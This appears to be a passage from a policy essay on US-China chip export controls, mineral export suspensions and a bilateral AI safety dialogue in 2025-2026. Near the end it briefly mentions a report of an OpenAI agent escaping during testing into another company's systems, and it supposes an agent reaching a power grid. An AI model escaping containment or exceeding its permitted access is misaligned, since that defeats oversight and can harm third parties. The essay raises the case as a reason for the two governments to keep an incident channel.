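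John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

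China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry did not say what the countermeasures would be, and neither ministry threatened to leave the AI dialogue.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen. Trump assured Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge", the two countries would never have a problem, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump told reporters they had discussed AI, and Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. China's official summary did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump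 basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

### What happened to the minerals

China's suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to lapse on 27 November. Beijing could have retaliated for the chip rule by letting the suspension lapse. Instead, on 24 November, five days after the chip rule took effect, the commerce ministry extended it until 27 January 2027 (People's Daily Online, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

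| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025)** | Never suspended |
| **Controls on five more rare earths, processing equipment and some battery materials (October 2025)** | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| **Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States (December 2024)** | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
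| **Ban on military and civilian (dual-use) goods for American military users (December 2024)** | Never suspended |

In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Chinese trade researcher Zhou Mi called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". Beijing may instead have wanted to keep the threat for later. The two suspensions now end 17 days apart, so if the truce collapses, China can let the rare earth controls return first and see how Washington reacts before deciding on gallium.

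At the start of December, the truce deadline was still 10 January. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami that month and extend the truce.

### Which measures were linked

| | What moved together | Evidence of a link | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June 2025** | Rare earth licences and chip design software | Both sides settled them in one deal | Helped China design chips |
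| **July 2025** | Rare earth magnets and H20 sales | American officials said so | More computing power available to China |
| **October 2025** | Chinese mineral controls and the American blacklist rule | One deal | Fewer limits on Chinese companies |
| **December 2025** | The truce and H200 sales | None published | More computing power available to China |
| **September 2026** | The truce, tariff cuts and the AI dialogue | Same summit, separate promises | Talks, no limits |
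| **November 2026** | The chip rule and the mineral suspensions | A general Chinese threat, so far not carried out | Less computing power for China |

The proven links all connect one economic control with another. No public agreement in these two years made trade, minerals or chips conditional on a limit to AI development. The statement on military decisions comes closest to AI restraint, but neither government described it as a concession made in exchange for anything.

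Trade may have made the race harder to restrain, because American officials appear to have held back chip controls to protect the truce. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), reporters asked Trump why the Commerce Department had been slow to act against Megaspeed. He suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood "both sides of it."

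If Trump was right, mutual dependence changed how a government acted on AI by giving Chinese companies more time to use American chips. The evidence for this is mixed. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, had asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and had carried out checks in Singapore. A criminal investigation can delay new restrictions for reasons unrelated to diplomacy.

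### Did mutual dependence prevent escalation?

Trade dependence seems to have shortened the escalations between the United States and China in 2025, though it did not prevent them. Both governments knew how much they traded with each other when they raised tariffs above 100 per cent in April, and they came close to doing so again in October. Negotiators in Geneva reversed most of the first escalation about five weeks after it began. The second lasted about a month, from the American blacklist rule to the meeting in Busan.

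China's responses to American export controls have also become milder. On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, and China announced the gallium ban the next day. In 2025 China responded to the blacklist rule after ten days, with its October controls. In November 2026 it responded to the data centre rule with a warning, then extended the suspension of its 2024 gallium ban.

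Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and each had its own circumstances. In November 2026 Xi was about to host leaders from around the Pacific and had little wish to spoil the occasion. He was also due to visit Miami within weeks. Because of the 90-day period for existing data centres, the rule had not yet done its full damage. Beijing could still retaliate in January, when both suspensions run out.

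Neither government had fully kept its side of the truce. Apart from soybeans, China had made only a fraction of the farm purchases it had promised, and its rare earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war. The record was poor by the standard Harding (2026) had proposed in September in *Xi Comes to Washington*, which urged Americans to judge the summit by whether the two governments carried out existing commitments instead of by how many new ones they announced.

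Partial delivery was deliberate, at least in part. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that the Chinese had learned not to fulfil a promise all at once. "They'll do it step by step," he said. This is close to Schelling's advice on dividing a bargain. Delivering in steps can help maintain a truce between governments that do not trust each other, but it also lets each complain that the other has not delivered.

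The short extensions also weaken the threat of ending trade cooperation, because a government that expects to lose the truce soon has little to fear from losing it as a punishment. In the earlier example, that threat counted as 16. It falls to about 10 if there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the truce will lapse anyway, and to about 3 if there is a 10 per cent chance at every two-month deadline. Frequent deadlines do let each side respond quickly to a breach, and the two governments may be more confident of renewal than these numbers assume. Even so, a truce with a few weeks left gives weak support to a promise about AI that has to last for years.

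### Why did the AI talks continue?

By early December the AI dialogue was only a few weeks old and had faced few tests. The main evidence of its resilience is that China did not suspend it after the chip rule and that the presidents still discussed AI in Shenzhen. The launch itself is not evidence, because Bessent announced it five days before the rule. On 23 November Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) described the dialogue and the incident channel as moving forward. A much better test will be whether officials meet again after Chinese companies start losing access to rented chips.

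One explanation is that the talks require very little of either country. Officials have promised only to exchange views and to tell each other about incidents, and neither country has to change what its developers do. According to a commentary from Tsinghua University, China had yet to set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, which would make sense if Beijing regarded the talks mainly as a gesture.

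The ease of holding talks cannot fully explain why the AI dialogue continued, because such talks are also easy to cancel, as happened with the climate talks in 2022. There must have been some other reason to keep the dialogue, or to let the dispute over chips pass without protest.

Beijing may have wanted to play for time. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in the same Reuters report, said that Xi's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". On this view, China uses each summit to delay new tariffs and controls while its chipmakers catch up, and the AI dialogue gives Washington another reason to keep the relationship calm. Washington issued the chip rule anyway, which counts against this account, but the rule might have come sooner or been harsher without the meetings.

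The more hopeful explanation is that both governments worry about the same accidents. The Tsinghua commentary mentions a report that an OpenAI agent escaped during testing into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If a Chinese or American agent did this to a power grid in the other country, officials would need a quick way to say it was not an attack. In the newsletter AI Safety in China, a Chinese expert who dismissed a "sweeping cooperation framework" as unrealistic still wanted the two countries to compare safety tests and rehearse such incidents together. A government with these worries would keep the channel open during a quarrel over chips, because it would be most likely to misread an accident then.

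These explanations differ over what would happen if the truce ended. If the dialogue is a gesture or a way to play for time, Beijing would probably drop it once Washington raised tariffs again. If the dialogue rests on shared fear, officials would keep meeting. So far, neither the truce nor the dialogue has existed without the other.

The next disruption may come from Congress. After the Nvidia scandal, a senator introduced a bill to end China's normal trade status. The House had already passed a bill to limit remote access to chips, and other bills would let Congress review licences for chip sales. If they pass, an American president will have less to offer or withhold in future talks, much as Nixon did after Congress took control of his tariff promise to Moscow.
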